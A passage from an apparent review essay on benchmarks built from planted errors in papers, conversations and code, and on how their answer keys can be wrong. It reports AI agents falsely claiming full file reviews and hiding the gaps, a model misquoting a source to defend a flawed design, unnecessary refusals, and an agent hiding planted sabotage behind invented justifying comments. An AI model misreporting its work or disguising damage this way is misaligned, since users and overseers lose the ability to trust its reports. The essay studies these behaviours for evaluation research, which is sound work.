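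The scanners often raised false alarms when they had no information about a benchmark's purpose. In CVE-Bench, the agents' task is to break into software, which includes looking for hidden information, but the scanners flagged almost every transcript for it. The accuracy figures may also be somewhat too high, because the reviewers could see the scanners' verdicts before giving their own.

Mohl and colleagues also calculate how many transcripts somebody must check before concluding that fewer than 5% are flawed. If a scanner catches half of all flaws, about 120 transcripts with no flags are enough. If it catches only a quarter, as with unclear answer formats, about 240 are needed. PROBE's search for artefacts stopped after a clean sample of five items.

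These scanners can't detect a scoring fault that leaves no trace in the transcript, and a wrong key may be invisible if the transcript omits the recorded answer. BenchGuard's approach suits LoCoMo's errors better. A model that compared the key with the text given to a memory system should find that the text doesn't mention a Ferrari. The approach would work less well on PROBE, where an accidental second problem doesn't contradict anything and the auditor would have to search about 80 documents for it.

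Submitting answers known to be wrong exposed the problem with LoCoMo's judge, but none of the three methods includes this test. Each answer takes one call to a small model, so anyone building a benchmark with a judge could run the test before release.

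## FLAWS, Tampered ML and RankJudge: errors planted in papers and conversations

A generator that plants an error in an existing text does not have to invent the material around it, so it has fewer chances to create accidental problems. But a published research paper may already contain an error as serious as the planted one. As in PROBE, a model that reports the existing error gets no credit if the answer key lists only the planted one. Several recent benchmarks were designed to avoid this problem in different ways.

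### How FLAWS breaks a paper's claim

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, test whether models can find serious errors in research papers, so that human reviewers know where to look. They started from 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose peer-reviewed papers to reduce the risk that a model might find a real mistake and lose credit for it. How much peer review lowers that risk is unknown, and Xi and colleagues cite controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and recommended acceptance.

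The generator, either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads a paper's source text and lists the main falsifiable claims. For each claim, it rewrites one or more passages so that the paper no longer supports the claim, and it explains what is now wrong. The generator is instructed to introduce conceptual mistakes that a real author might make, and to avoid typos, wrong citations and sentences that plainly contradict those around them.

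One of the papers is about collusion rings, groups of reviewers who try to get assigned to one another's submissions. The conference in the paper's experiments assigns reviewers by a score that combines T, the similarity between a reviewer's work and a submission, with the reviewer's bid to review it. In the original paper,

score = ½T × 2^b,

where b is 1 if the reviewer bid on the submission and 0 otherwise, so a bid doubles the score. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the formula to

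score = ½T + 0.1b.

At T = 0.52, the mean in one of the paper's datasets, a bid now adds only 0.10 to the score, down from 0.26. According to Gemini's explanation, bids this weak can't support the paper's claim that colluders can obtain up to 30% of the assignments they want without detection.

The evidence in this item is probably insufficient. The new formula is a plausible way to reward bids, and nothing in it contradicts the reported 30%. A reader would have to rerun the experiment or know the formula the conference really used to establish that the figure would have been lower. A careful reader of the paper alone could only suspect a problem. Xi and colleagues require that every error be identifiable from the text, and in one round of human checks, they found only one error in 58 that broke this rule.

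### Removing giveaways and easy errors

A planted error makes a poor test if the new text announces it or if any model would notice it. Xi and colleagues therefore apply a series of filters, most of which use a fresh copy of the generator:

| Errors remaining after each step | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 9,154 | 4,025 |
| The text neither announces the error nor just points out an existing weakness | 9,105 | 4,008 |
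| The generator predicts that a model would rarely find it | 1,722 | 3,373 |
| A program can locate the passage to replace | 1,358 | 2,971 |
| The generator fails to find it in the altered paper | 632 | 1,560 |
| The altered paper compiles into a PDF | 468 | 1,287 |
| One error per paper | 265 | 448 |

The last row adds up to 713 paper-error pairs. Generators sometimes misquote the passage they are replacing, so the program in the fourth row drops an error unless it finds a passage at least 90% similar to the quotation. In the next step, Xi and colleagues tell the generator that a claim has been altered to make it wrong, ask it to find the error, and discard every error it finds.

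Filtering for difficulty can raise the share of invalid errors, because no model can find an error that isn't there. An invalid error passes this filter unless the generator happens to flag the same passage for another reason. If 2% of 1,000 errors were invalid and the generator found 60% of the valid ones, the invalid share would rise to about 5%. In practice the problem seems limited, since graduate-level researchers judged 57 of 59 GPT-5 errors and 53 of 59 Gemini errors valid. The first filter should have caught the rejected ones, which restated an assumption, reframed a simplification or highlighted a limitation already implicit in the paper.

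### Ten guesses at the location

The tested model receives the PDF and returns up to ten passages, with the most serious error first. Its score at k is the share of papers in which at least one of its first k passages matches the planted error. No passage may be longer than the longest one in the answer key, since otherwise a model could quote the whole paper.

A program compares each returned passage with each passage in the key:

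similarity = 1 − d / max(m, n),

where m and n are the lengths of the two passages in words and d is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. A similarity above 0.5 counts as a match. The program also compares parts of the longer passages, and a judge can accept matches that the formula misses. This method agreed with people on 246 of the 253 cases where two annotators had reached the same verdict.

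| Model | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 | Median passages returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4 or 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

GPT-5's 39.1% was the best result in November 2025, and OpenAI has since released several stronger models. Scoring at k = 10 also favours models that use more of their guesses. GPT-5 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 19 points at k = 10 but by less than four at k = 3.

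Allowing ten guesses makes the test more tolerant of faults already in the paper, because a model can list nine of them and still succeed with the tenth guess. In about three quarters of the papers where GPT-5 found the planted error, it ranked some other passage higher. In the collusion paper, Grok 4 listed the altered formula sixth, and Gemini 2.5 Pro never found it. Both models, though made by different companies, ranked a passage about compensating for missing authorship data as the most serious problem. That passage was in the original paper, and the method it describes may be an acceptable simplification rather than an error.

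Nobody has graded these other passages. GPT-5 missed the planted error in about 434 papers and returned roughly 3,700 passages for them, based on its average of 8.5 per paper. Experts could read a sample to estimate how many describe real errors. An easier check would be to give the model the original papers as well. If it flags a passage in both versions, it is responding to the original text.

The scoring may also reward models that don't find the error. The answer key contains the edited passage and every other passage that the edit makes untrue. For the collusion paper, it includes five statements that the colluders succeed, one of which summarizes the main finding. A model that quoted this summary would get credit without noticing the formula. Every planted error undermines one of a paper's main claims, so a program that copied out the ten most prominent claims might do fairly well.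 The tested model has to explain its choices, but only the location counts, and the judge is instructed not to assess whether a criticism is correct. Running the claim-copying program would show how much of the 39.1% requires finding an error.

### Two versions of one experiment

A builder can avoid most of the trouble with existing faults by showing the model the sound version too. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, October 2026) does this with 1,858 pairs of experiment designs. Its generator turns an experiment from a highly rated machine-learning paper into a proposal of about 1,000 words. It then plans a methodological flaw, such as tuning a method on the test data, and edits the proposal to include it. The median edit changes 2% of the text, or about 20 words.

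The tested model receives the research question and both designs and chooses the sounder one. The original design is always the correct answer, even if it has flaws. For example, if the published experiment used too small a sample, both designs have that flaw, so it gives the model no reason to prefer either.

Ebadian and colleagues used models to check that the original proposal was faithful to the paper and that the edit did not accidentally match another experiment in it. The models also rejected a pair if one way of running the experiment would satisfy both descriptions, if a reader would need the paper to recognise the flaw, or if the wording gave the edit away. Finally, the researchers removed pairs that a panel of models found easy.

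Each model sees every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and gets credit only if it chooses the original both times. Guessing would earn 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest. The order strongly affected some models' choices. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the original in about 66% of single presentations but did so in both orders for only 43% of the pairs.

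A model that remembers the published original could take a shortcut by recognising the paper's design instead of judging it. Ebadian and colleagues found that models do appeal to memory, but in their example the model misquoted the paper to defend the flawed version.

### Four grades for the reasons

A model that chooses the original in only one order may simply prefer whichever design comes first. To test this, Ebadian and colleagues took the 8,781 cases in which one of 19 models had been right in exactly one order. Claude Opus 4.7 then compared the model's reasoning in the correct presentation with the description of the planted flaw and gave it one of four grades:

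| Grade | What the model's reasoning identified | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The altered detail and the recorded reason why it is a flaw | 7,507 | 85.5% |
| Same element, different reason | The altered detail, but with another explanation | 1,266 | 14.4% |
| Different but valid flaw | A real flaw elsewhere in the design | 0 | 0% |
| Not found | No flaw | 8 | 0.1% |

Giving credit for valid but unplanned flaws would therefore change nothing in this audit, and Ebadian and colleagues report no rescored results. The main score would not change either, because it depends only on which design the model chose. A stricter rule that counted these answers only when the reason matched exactly would lower Opus 4.6's accuracy on single presentations by 1.9 points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 3.7.

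The zero is mostly due to the format, in which the model chooses between two designs that share about 98% of their text. A fault in the shared text is no reason to prefer either design, so a model that justifies its choice has to discuss the altered passage. The zero therefore doesn't show that models rarely notice unplanned flaws. The same grade would probably be common in FLAWS, where the model sees only the altered paper.

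The audit also covers only correct choices, but disputes about the wrong ones matter more. A model may choose the altered design because it rates the edit as an improvement, and its argument may be good. The human review gives some idea of how often this happens. Reviewers with graduate training in machine learning examined 210 pairs, one reviewer per pair. They first chose a design without knowing which was the original, then read the description of the flaw and judged whether it was real and consequential.

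In the blind round, reviewers chose the original in 59% of cases, and they accepted 93% of those pairs as valid after reading the description. In another 73 cases, reviewers preferred the altered design but still accepted the pair as valid in 46 of them. Some had presumably missed the flaw at first, but others may have deferred to a confident written explanation. A second blind reviewer for each pair would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

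Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of all pairs are valid. Reviewers who rejected a pair usually agreed that the edit changed the method but not that it made the experiment clearly worse. If 14% of the pairs are invalid, Opus 5's accuracy of 77.9% could mean an accuracy of 74% to 90% on the valid pairs, depending on how often its choice matched the answer key on the invalid ones.

Invalid pairs are also more common among the difficult ones. Reviewers accepted 93% of the pairs that three leading models had all solved, but only 66% of those that all three had missed. Removing easy items to keep a benchmark challenging therefore raises the share of invalid ones, and the filter in FLAWS could have this effect.

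Showing both versions also makes the task less like real reviewing, because a reviewer seldom has a sound copy of the same proposal to compare. When models scored each design separately from 0 to 100, Opus 5 gave the original the higher average in 68.8% of 1,000 pairs, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%. All the models tested did 4 to 19 points worse this way than when they saw both designs. The paired score measures how well a model judges a difference it can find by comparing two texts, which is easier than noticing the flaw in a single text.

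### One flaw in one turn of a conversation

The two texts in a pair can also be written separately, as in *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026), which tests models as judges. Each pair contains two conversations between a user and an assistant about the same source, such as a research paper or a company's annual report. In one conversation, a single answer contains one of seven types of planted flaw: a contradiction of an earlier answer, evasion, disorganisation, a fabricated answer, a forgotten instruction, a failure to ask for clarification or an unnecessary refusal.

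GPT-5.5 generates the two conversations separately, so a judge can't find the flaw by looking for the sentence that differs. The user creates the same difficulty in both to keep the comparison fair. For example, when the flaw is a fabricated answer, both users ask about something the source does not cover, and the good assistant admits this while the bad one invents an answer.

Because the two conversations in each pair are written separately, the supposedly better one can have faults of its own, a problem Tampered ML avoids. GPT-5.5 therefore also verifies each pair, checking that the plan is coherent, that the flaw appears in the intended turn and nowhere else, and that the source supports every factual claim outside the flawed turn. Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed. The filter is demanding, but the verifier is given the intended answer, so it does not search for faults as a reader without that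 answer would.

The tested judge must name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, and gets credit only if all three are right. With three turns and seven flaw types, a random guess would succeed once in 42 attempts (½ × ⅓ × 1/7), compared with once in two if only the preferred conversation counted. A judge that picks the better conversation because of its length or tone will therefore usually fail. But the rule also adds two labels, the turn and the flaw type, on which a careful judge could disagree with the answer key.

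### A refusal or an evasion

Tang and colleagues include a disputed case in their paper. A user asks whether certain "little indicator things" in a machine-learning method are learned or just picked somehow. The assistant correctly explains the rule that sets them, but says it can't determine whether they take part in backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a network during training. The source states that they do not, and the answer key labels the response an unnecessary refusal.

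The judge gpt-oss-20b chose the right conversation and turn but called the flaw evasion instead of unnecessary refusal, so it scored 0. Tang and colleagues concede that this was "a defensible reading". The two definitions overlap, since unnecessary refusal includes hedging on a question that the source answers and evasion includes hedging on the central claim. Unnecessary refusal fits better because its definition gives "I can't determine that" as an example. But under the audit's rules, a pair is ambiguous if its flaw fits more than one type, and the auditors labelled this one clean.

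A second example concerns the annual report of Monsanto, an agricultural company. A user asks how the risks of its two business segments are connected, and the second answer names several risks but avoids explaining how they work. All 21 judges identified evasion, but six placed it in the third turn instead of the second, and the results table shows that a seventh also missed the turn. Evasion is a matter of degree, so an answer that follows an evasive one may well be evasive too. Four judges also preferred the wrong conversation, including GPT-5.5, which had written and verified the pair. The lowest-ranked judge, gpt-oss-20b, got everything right. The auditors labelled this pair clean as well.

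Tang and colleagues attribute weak judges' overuse of "evasion" to a lack of ability. The weakest judge's share of "evasion" labels was 41.6 percentage points above the answer key's, whereas the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stayed within two points of the key's share for every type. They take this as proof that the seven types do not overlap. But matching the overall shares does not show agreement on individual pairs, because a refusal labelled as evasion and an evasion labelled as refusal cancel out. When Tang and colleagues stopped requiring the type labels, the ranking of the judges hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.968), so a builder who mainly wants a ranking could drop the labels and avoid disputes like the one over the refusal.

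### Dropping the hardest pairs

Tang and colleagues handle doubtful keys by rating judges and pairs on the same scale. If judge j has strength θj and pair q has difficulty θq, the model assumes that

probability that j is right about q = θj / (θj + θq).

Most judges, including strong ones, fail on a pair with a wrong key, so the pair receives a very high difficulty. Tang and colleagues first removed the pairs on which all the judges succeeded or all failed, leaving 703, and later dropped the hardest 5% of those that remained. FLAWS and Tampered ML, by contrast, removed easy items.

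The authors' audit of 120 of the 703 pairs supports the decision. They found 17 with a wrong or ambiguous label, mostly among the hardest. When they disagreed with the key, the strong judges' reasoning often helped, because it usually pointed to a competing flaw in the supposedly better conversation. A training experiment gives weaker support. A small model trained on the hardest fifth of the pairs did less than half as well as one trained on the easiest three fifths, which could mean the hard pairs have bad labels or are just harder to learn from.

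Dropping 5% of the pairs probably leaves many with faulty labels. If the audited rate of 14% held for the other 583 pairs, about 83 of them would be faulty. Even if all 34 pairs that Tang and colleagues removed for difficulty were faulty, at least 49 would remain among the final 652, or about 7.5%. The true number could be lower. The main text describes the 120 audited pairs as a random sample, but according to the annotation procedure, the auditors checked only pairs already suspected of noise, which would inflate the rate.

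These pairs affect the ranking much less than they affect the absolute scores. Restoring the hardest 5% left the order of the judges almost unchanged. But removing the hardest pairs also removes some correct ones, which are the most useful for comparing the best judges. The auditors could have read those 34 pairs in less time than the 120 they had already read, and kept the good ones.

### Altered and untouched steps

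Planted errors can also test the grader. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) grades solutions to engineering problems. Code generates each problem along with every intermediate value, so a program can check a model's arithmetic and final answer. A solution can pass both checks while misstating the physical rule it relies on, for example by giving the wrong condition for using a formula. Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct answers. The automatic checks flagged none of them, and each of four language-model judges labelled at most about a third as errors.

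Even a catch rate of a third could overstate how well judges detect errors, since some judges object to many steps whether or not they are wrong. A paired control corrects for this by having the judge grade the same step with and without the planted error. The error counts as caught only if the judge flags the altered step and passes the original.

A judge that flags 30% of all steps at random would appear to catch 18 of 60 planted errors. Under the paired rule it would catch about 13, because it would also flag some of the untouched versions (0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21). It would flag only the untouched step in about 13 pairs too, which shows that it can't tell the two apart. A builder should therefore report both numbers. The same control would suit FLAWS, where a passage would count only if the model flagged it in the altered paper and not in the original.

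Gull and colleagues also planted defects to check their human reviewers. Three experts in each of five branches of engineering reviewed 30 problem templates mixed with four defective ones, without knowing which were which. They rejected the defective templates in all 60 readings. This shows they were paying attention, though the result would mean less if the defects were obvious. In the same first round, a majority of the experts also rejected 15 of the 147 real templates that a panel of language models had passed, for problems nobody had planted. The experts could report these problems because they were asked to judge whether each template was sound, and could reject it for any good reason.

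### Planted defects as a measure of reading

Other defects in a file do much less harm when the planted ones serve only to show what an agent has read. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues used planted defects this way in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (September 2026). They asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and compared each final report with a record of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap.

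Each collection contains one to four planted defects, and a registry lists every line needed to recognise each one. Before the experiment, Smyth and colleagues checked that a model given only the relevant files reported every defect, that it stopped reporting a defect once they removed it, and that every listed file was necessary. These checks test whether the listed evidence is sufficient and, for the most part, whether it is necessary. They did not include a search for other defects, but the scoring does not need one, because a judge only decides whether the report mentions each planted defect and agents are not penalised for reporting others.

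Agents reported the defect 83.2% of the time when all the listed lines had reached them, and 1.8% of the time when any were missing. Like a partial-input test, the second figure shows that agents could rarely guess a defect or infer it from part of the evidence. A reported defect is therefore good evidence that the agent read the relevant lines. An unreported defect is weaker evidence that it didn't, since agents left out about one in six defects even when they had all the lines. Some agents may have seen the defect but considered other problems more important, so an unplanned defect could still affect the result.

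Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more (76.8%), so the false claim did not cause the extra misses, but it hid the incomplete review from the user.

The scoring ignores both false alarms and real defects that were not planted. An agent that listed every suspicious line could score very well on the planted defects even if its report had too many false alarms to be useful. This matters little for Smyth and colleagues, who wanted to know whether agents had read what they claimed to have read. Someone who used the same scores to choose a code reviewer would also need people to check the other problems listed in each report.

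## Bugs planted in code, compared with real bugs

Someone has to judge whether an error planted in a paper or an office file really is an error, but a builder who plants a bug in a program can run the program to see whether its behaviour changes. Many benchmarks therefore keep a planted bug only if at least one test passes on the original program and fails on the altered one. This shows that the bug has an effect, but not that it is as hard to find as a real bug.

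*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared planted and real bugs. Twelve language models each reviewed 42 circuit designs with real bugs and the same designs with planted bugs. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%).

### What a test can confirm

The planted bugs in that comparison were mutations, which are small automatic edits such as replacing one operator with another. The edited program is called a mutant. Suppose a program charges the adult price if a customer's age is at least 18, and a mutation changes this to "more than 18". Tests with customers aged 12 and 40 pass on both versions. A test with an 18-year-old fails on the mutant, which confirms that the edit changed the program's behaviour.

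If every test still passes after an edit meant to plant a bug, the tests may be too weak, or the edit may have changed nothing observable. A program with an edit of the second kind is called an equivalent mutant. For example, changing "at least 18" to "more than 17" produces one if ages are always whole numbers. A benchmark that included it would require models to find a bug that doesn't exist. No procedure can identify every equivalent mutant, so builders usually discard all edits that pass the tests. This also removes edits that introduced bugs the tests missed, even though bugs often reach users because no test caught them.

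*Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wang and others on two collections of Java bugs. Mutants written by language models behaved more like real bugs than rule-based mutants did, but they more often failed to compile or were equivalent to the original code.

A failing test proves only that the program did something the test does not allow. The test may be faulty or require something the specification never mentions. A program that passes every test can still contain bugs. RTLReviewBench has examples of both misleading failures and misleading passes.

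### Real bugs and mutants in the same circuits

Mahmud had models review code in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each time, a model received a specification and one module, a self-contained part of a circuit, and had to judge without running the code whether the module was correct. The main set has 114 designs, each with a correct module and a buggy one, which the models never saw together.

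The correct modules show how often a model raises false alarms. GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the bugs in the main set but rejected 58.8% of the correct modules. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5% of the bugs and rejected 1.8% of the correct modules.

For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also had a mutant of the correct module. The specification and the correct module stayed the same, so only the type of bug differed. The models missed 28 real bugs and 9 mutants, a larger difference than chance would explain (p < 0.001, McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where a model caught one bug and missed the other). Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, accounts for 9 of the missed real bugs and 4 of the missed mutants. The other models missed 19 of 462 real bugs and 5 of 462 mutants, so the difference does not depend on Llama alone.

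The p-value probably overstates the certainty, since the 504 verdicts cover only 42 designs. If one bug is especially hard to spot, several models will miss it, and the test counts each miss as separate evidence. The "real" bugs in this comparison come from Qwen2.5-Coder models that tried and failed to write a correct circuit, not from humans. The result suggests that a model's accidental bugs are harder to spot than mutants, but it doesn't show how either compares with human engineers' bugs.

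The difficulty of the mutants also depends on the choice of edits. Across the full set of 50 mutants, the models missed a bug 10 times out of 600. Six of those misses were on an edit that swaps the two outcomes of a conditional expression. The models missed this edit 5% of the time, about as often as the real bugs, but they caught every mutant with a swapped logical operator. A builder could therefore make a mutation benchmark harder or easier by changing the mix of edits.

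The models rejected 22.0% of the correct modules in the comparison with real bugs and 20.6% in the comparison with mutants. Mahmud correctly concludes that mutants reveal nothing new about false alarms, but the two rates had to be similar because the models read the same correct modules both times. The small difference between the rates is a measure of noise. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 with extended thinking rejected three correct modules the first time and one the second. For most single models, the gap between missed real bugs and missed mutants is no larger than that two-module difference, so only the pooled result means much.

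The rate of false rejection also depends on the answer format. By default, the models had to give a verdict before a reason, which caused much of what looked like poor judgement of circuits. When Mahmud asked for the reason first and told the models to trace the circuit's logic, GPT-4.1's false rejections in the main set fell from 58.8% to 19.3%. Its missed bugs rose from 1.8% to 8.8%, but overall accuracy improved by 16 points.

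### Bugs that existed only in the simulator

In an earlier version of the main set, which had 120 designs, ten of the buggy modules came from a fine-tuned code generator. Three of the ten had exactly the same logic as the correct version, but failed because they contained a delay that put the simulated output out of step with the test's clock. Mahmud found this by examining failures in which the module's output differed only slightly from the expected output. Most models had missed 30 to 50% of the ten modules, which had seemed to reveal a blind spot.

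A model that correctly accepted those three modules had a recorded miss rate of 30% even if it made no mistakes. Nine of the twelve models missed nothing in the other seven modules.

Mahmud found three more false bugs, caused by how the simulator handles the first instant of a run. Together, the six modules made up 5% of the set but accounted for 59 of the 118 recorded misses. They resemble equivalent mutants in that the code change does not affect the circuit's logic, but they fail a test, so the usual filter cannot remove them. A formal equivalence check, which compares two circuits on all possible inputs, would be a stronger safeguard than reading suspicious cases by hand.

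### Sabotage with invented excuses

A bug can have a real effect and still be unlike anything an engineer would write. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had a model agent plant bugs in working machine-learning projects. The agent could choose any bugs, but it had to change a set number of files and lines, and the altered project had to crash or score clearly worse than the original.

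Wu and colleagues then applied each edit alone to the clean project. In the initial pool of 364 edits, 97 (27%) did not materially change the graded test score. Such an edit can pass the first check because other edits in the same project lower the score. The researchers removed nearly all of them from the three easier levels of the benchmark, which have one, five and ten bugs per project. Otherwise, models would have lost credit for leaving harmless code unchanged.

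Claude Opus 5 rated the realism of each edit from 1, for overt sabotage, to 5, for a mistake that a competent engineer might make. The mean was 3.40. One bug rated 5 puts the model into training mode once, before the training loop, instead of at the start of each round. The first validation pass switches the model to evaluation mode, and it stays there for the rest of training.

Twenty-one edits received the lowest rating, 1. In the published examples, a comment justifies the damage with an invented fact about the dataset or a software library. In a hypothetical case, the agent might shift every label by one and add a comment that the labels in this file start at 1, when they start at 0. About 7% of the 222 distinct bugs in the three easier levels have this rating. A machine-learning practitioner who had not seen the ratings judged 27 of 30 sampled bugs plausible. This is one person's opinion,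 and with a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%.

The comments could raise or lower scores. A model might leave a bug in place because a comment justifies it, or it might learn to look for bugs where a comment justifies an odd line. Removing all comments from the projects and running the models again would show which effect is stronger.

More realistic bugs are also harder to repair. Claude Sonnet 5 completely removed 16% of the bugs rated 4 or 5 for realism, compared with 27 to 28% of the less realistic ones. All ten models that Wu and colleagues examined bug by bug did worst on the most realistic group. A benchmark with many crude bugs will therefore overestimate how well models repair realistic ones. But some of the realistic bugs are debatable modelling choices, such as discarding most of the negative examples before training. Keeping such a setting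 may reflect a different modelling choice from the answer key rather than a failure to detect the bug.

DebugBench has much cruder giveaways. GPT-4 made the benchmark's 4,253 buggy programs from solutions to programming exercises. Szalontai and colleagues found a variable named "unclosedString" whose value starts with "bug introduction", an expression with the word "bug" in the middle, and a comment that reads "Here is the bug". They give no count of such labels, but they found that 832 of the 1,414 Python programs (59%) have syntax errors. Python's parser rejects these programs and usually reports where parsing failed, so a high score on them shows little about finding errors in logic.

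Szalontai's team built a competing benchmark, MegaBugFix, which avoids these faults by training the generator on human mistakes. Each training example pairs a rejected answer to a programming problem with an accepted answer by the same person. The generator writes each change as a diff, a list of lines to delete and insert. A filter then discards any program that Python can't parse or that still passes its tests.

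### Can people recognise a synthetic bug?

Another way to get realistic bugs is to let a model introduce them by accident. In *SWE-Synth*, Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025) delete the body of a function but keep its name, inputs and documentation. A model then writes a new body without seeing the original, and the researchers keep the result if at least one test fails. They kept 9,459 of 21,804 attempts.

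One example comes from a class that encodes data as text. In one version, the model left out the code that handles invalid input, a common human mistake. In another, it called a different encoding function from the same library, and a test failed because the two functions format their output slightly differently. If the documentation didn't specify the format, the second version is a reasonable reading of it rather than a bug.

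Pham and colleagues then showed real and synthetic bugs to 11 people with Python experience and asked which was which. They gave 377 answers and were right 55% of the time. The participants recognised 65% of the real bugs but only 45% of the synthetic ones.

Pham's team reasonably concludes that the synthetic bugs are hard to distinguish from real ones. Participants correctly identified only 45% of the synthetic bugs, partly because they answered "real" 60% of the time. They also called 35% of the real bugs synthetic, and the ten-point difference suggests a slight ability to tell the two apart. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for overall accuracy would run from about 50% to 60%, so the results are consistent with either guessing or modest skill.

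For each bug, the participants also saw the fix, the error log and a short description written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The fix and the log may have helped them. The descriptions may have made the task harder, because the same model described both the real and the synthetic bugs and probably made them sound more alike.

*SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three software engineers compare a synthetic bug with a real one from the same context and decide by majority vote which they would be more likely to meet at work. The synthetic bugs came from a model trained on 13,407 real bug fixes to turn the corrected code back into the faulty version. In a variant called SWE-at-Scale+, the trained model describes the change in words, and a second model makes it without being told that it will cause a bug.

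The table compares these methods with the best version of LLM-Rewrite, which works much like SWE-Synth. A method's usability is the share of starting points for which it produced, within five attempts, a non-trivial bug that broke a test.

| Method | How the bug arises | Usability | Engineers preferred the synthetic bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-at-Scale+ | A trained model describes a change and another model makes it | 94.0% | 61.2% |
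| SWE-at-Scale | A trained model writes the faulty change directly | 72.6% | 55.9% |
| LLM-Rewrite | A model rewrites a function without seeing the original | 72.2% | 51.8% |

Methods that told a model to insert a bug on purpose had substantially lower preference rates, which fits the evidence from BuggyMLE and DebugBench. If synthetic bugs were just like real ones, the engineers would choose them half the time, so a higher preference rate indicates greater realism only up to 50%. Chen and colleagues treat it as greater realism above 50% too. At 61.2%, the engineers found the synthetic bugs more typical than real ones, perhaps because real bugs are often strange. By the 50% standard, LLM-Rewrite is the most realistic method, at 51.8%.

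### If people cannot tell, can models?

There are good reasons to think a model might recognise a synthetic bug even if experienced programmers can't, though none of these studies tests this directly.

A person judges a bug from a few noticeable features, while a program can combine many weak ones. Suppose a program had 101 independent clues, each of which correctly identified a bug as planted or real 55% of the time. A majority vote among them would be right about 84% of the time. Clues in real code are not independent, so the gain would be smaller, but human accuracy of 55% does not rule out a much better classifier.

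A clue to the bug's location would do more damage to a benchmark than a clue to its origin. In SWE-Synth, a language model wrote the faulty function, whereas people presumably wrote most of the code around it. A tested model could start its search at the function with the unusual style. Participants who saw a short snippet had little chance to notice the difference in style.

A benchmark builder could weaken this shortcut by keeping the rewritten functions that pass all their tests, which Pham and colleagues discard, and putting several into each project. The style would then no longer identify the bug. If models did worse at finding the bug, the style had probably been helping them, although the builder would first have to check that the extra functions hadn't introduced bugs of their own.

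Chen and colleagues provide indirect evidence that models respond differently to bugs that look realistic to people. Four models tried to repair real bugs and synthetic bugs planted in the same files. The real bugs came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems that users reported on GitHub. The table shows the percentage they solved. The LLM-Rewrite row is for bugs written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

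| Bugs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real (SWE-bench Verified) | 91.8 | 69.6 | 94.0 | 97.0 |
| LLM-Rewrite | 67.8 | 25.1 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
| SWE-at-Scale | 48.5 | 31.7 | 42.2 | 44.4 |
| SWE-at-Scale+ | 33.2 | 16.8 | 35.3 | 37.0 |

The bugs that the engineers found most realistic were by far the hardest for the models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked third on the real bugs but first on two of the three synthetic sets. The engineers' judgements of realism therefore did not predict the models' scores.

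These results don't show that the models recognised anything as synthetic. SWE-bench Verified has been public for years, so the models may have seen its fixes in training. The synthetic bugs may also be harder, as Chen and colleagues believe. Some of the synthetic tasks may be unfair, because a model writes each problem report, and a sensible repair will fail if the report leaves out a detail that the tests require. Having people attempt a sample of the tasks that no model solved would help separate hard bugs from incomplete reports.

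Researchers could easily test whether planting a bug leaves a trace in the code. One way is to train a classifier to tell real bugs from synthetic ones in some projects, then test it on others. Another is to give a model the code without the problem report or the failing tests and ask which function contains the bug. If the model does much better on synthetic bugs than on real ones of similar size, planting probably left a trace.

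### Bugs that were already there

Code that passes its tests can still contain bugs that were there before the planted ones, so a correct report of an older bug can receive no credit, as in FLAWS, or count as a false alarm.

*Beyond Single Bugs* (Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that can penalize models for reporting real flaws. A model inserted one, three, five or nine security flaws into files of public code from GitHub, and the tested models had to list every type of flaw in each file. The answer key contains only the inserted flaws, because the researchers treat the original files as clean. If a file with one inserted flaw already had a flaw of another type, a model that reports both has a precision of 50%, while a model that reports only the inserted flaw gets a perfect score.

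The published results can't show how often this happens, because precision is almost always 100%. Across the 1,000 C files with one inserted flaw each, GPT-4o-mini found 90% of the flaws and never reported a type that wasn't in the key. That is hard to believe for a model choosing from 25 types of flaw. Perhaps the scoring program discarded reports outside the key, although the published formula counts them. Mistral's results for Python and C also match to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

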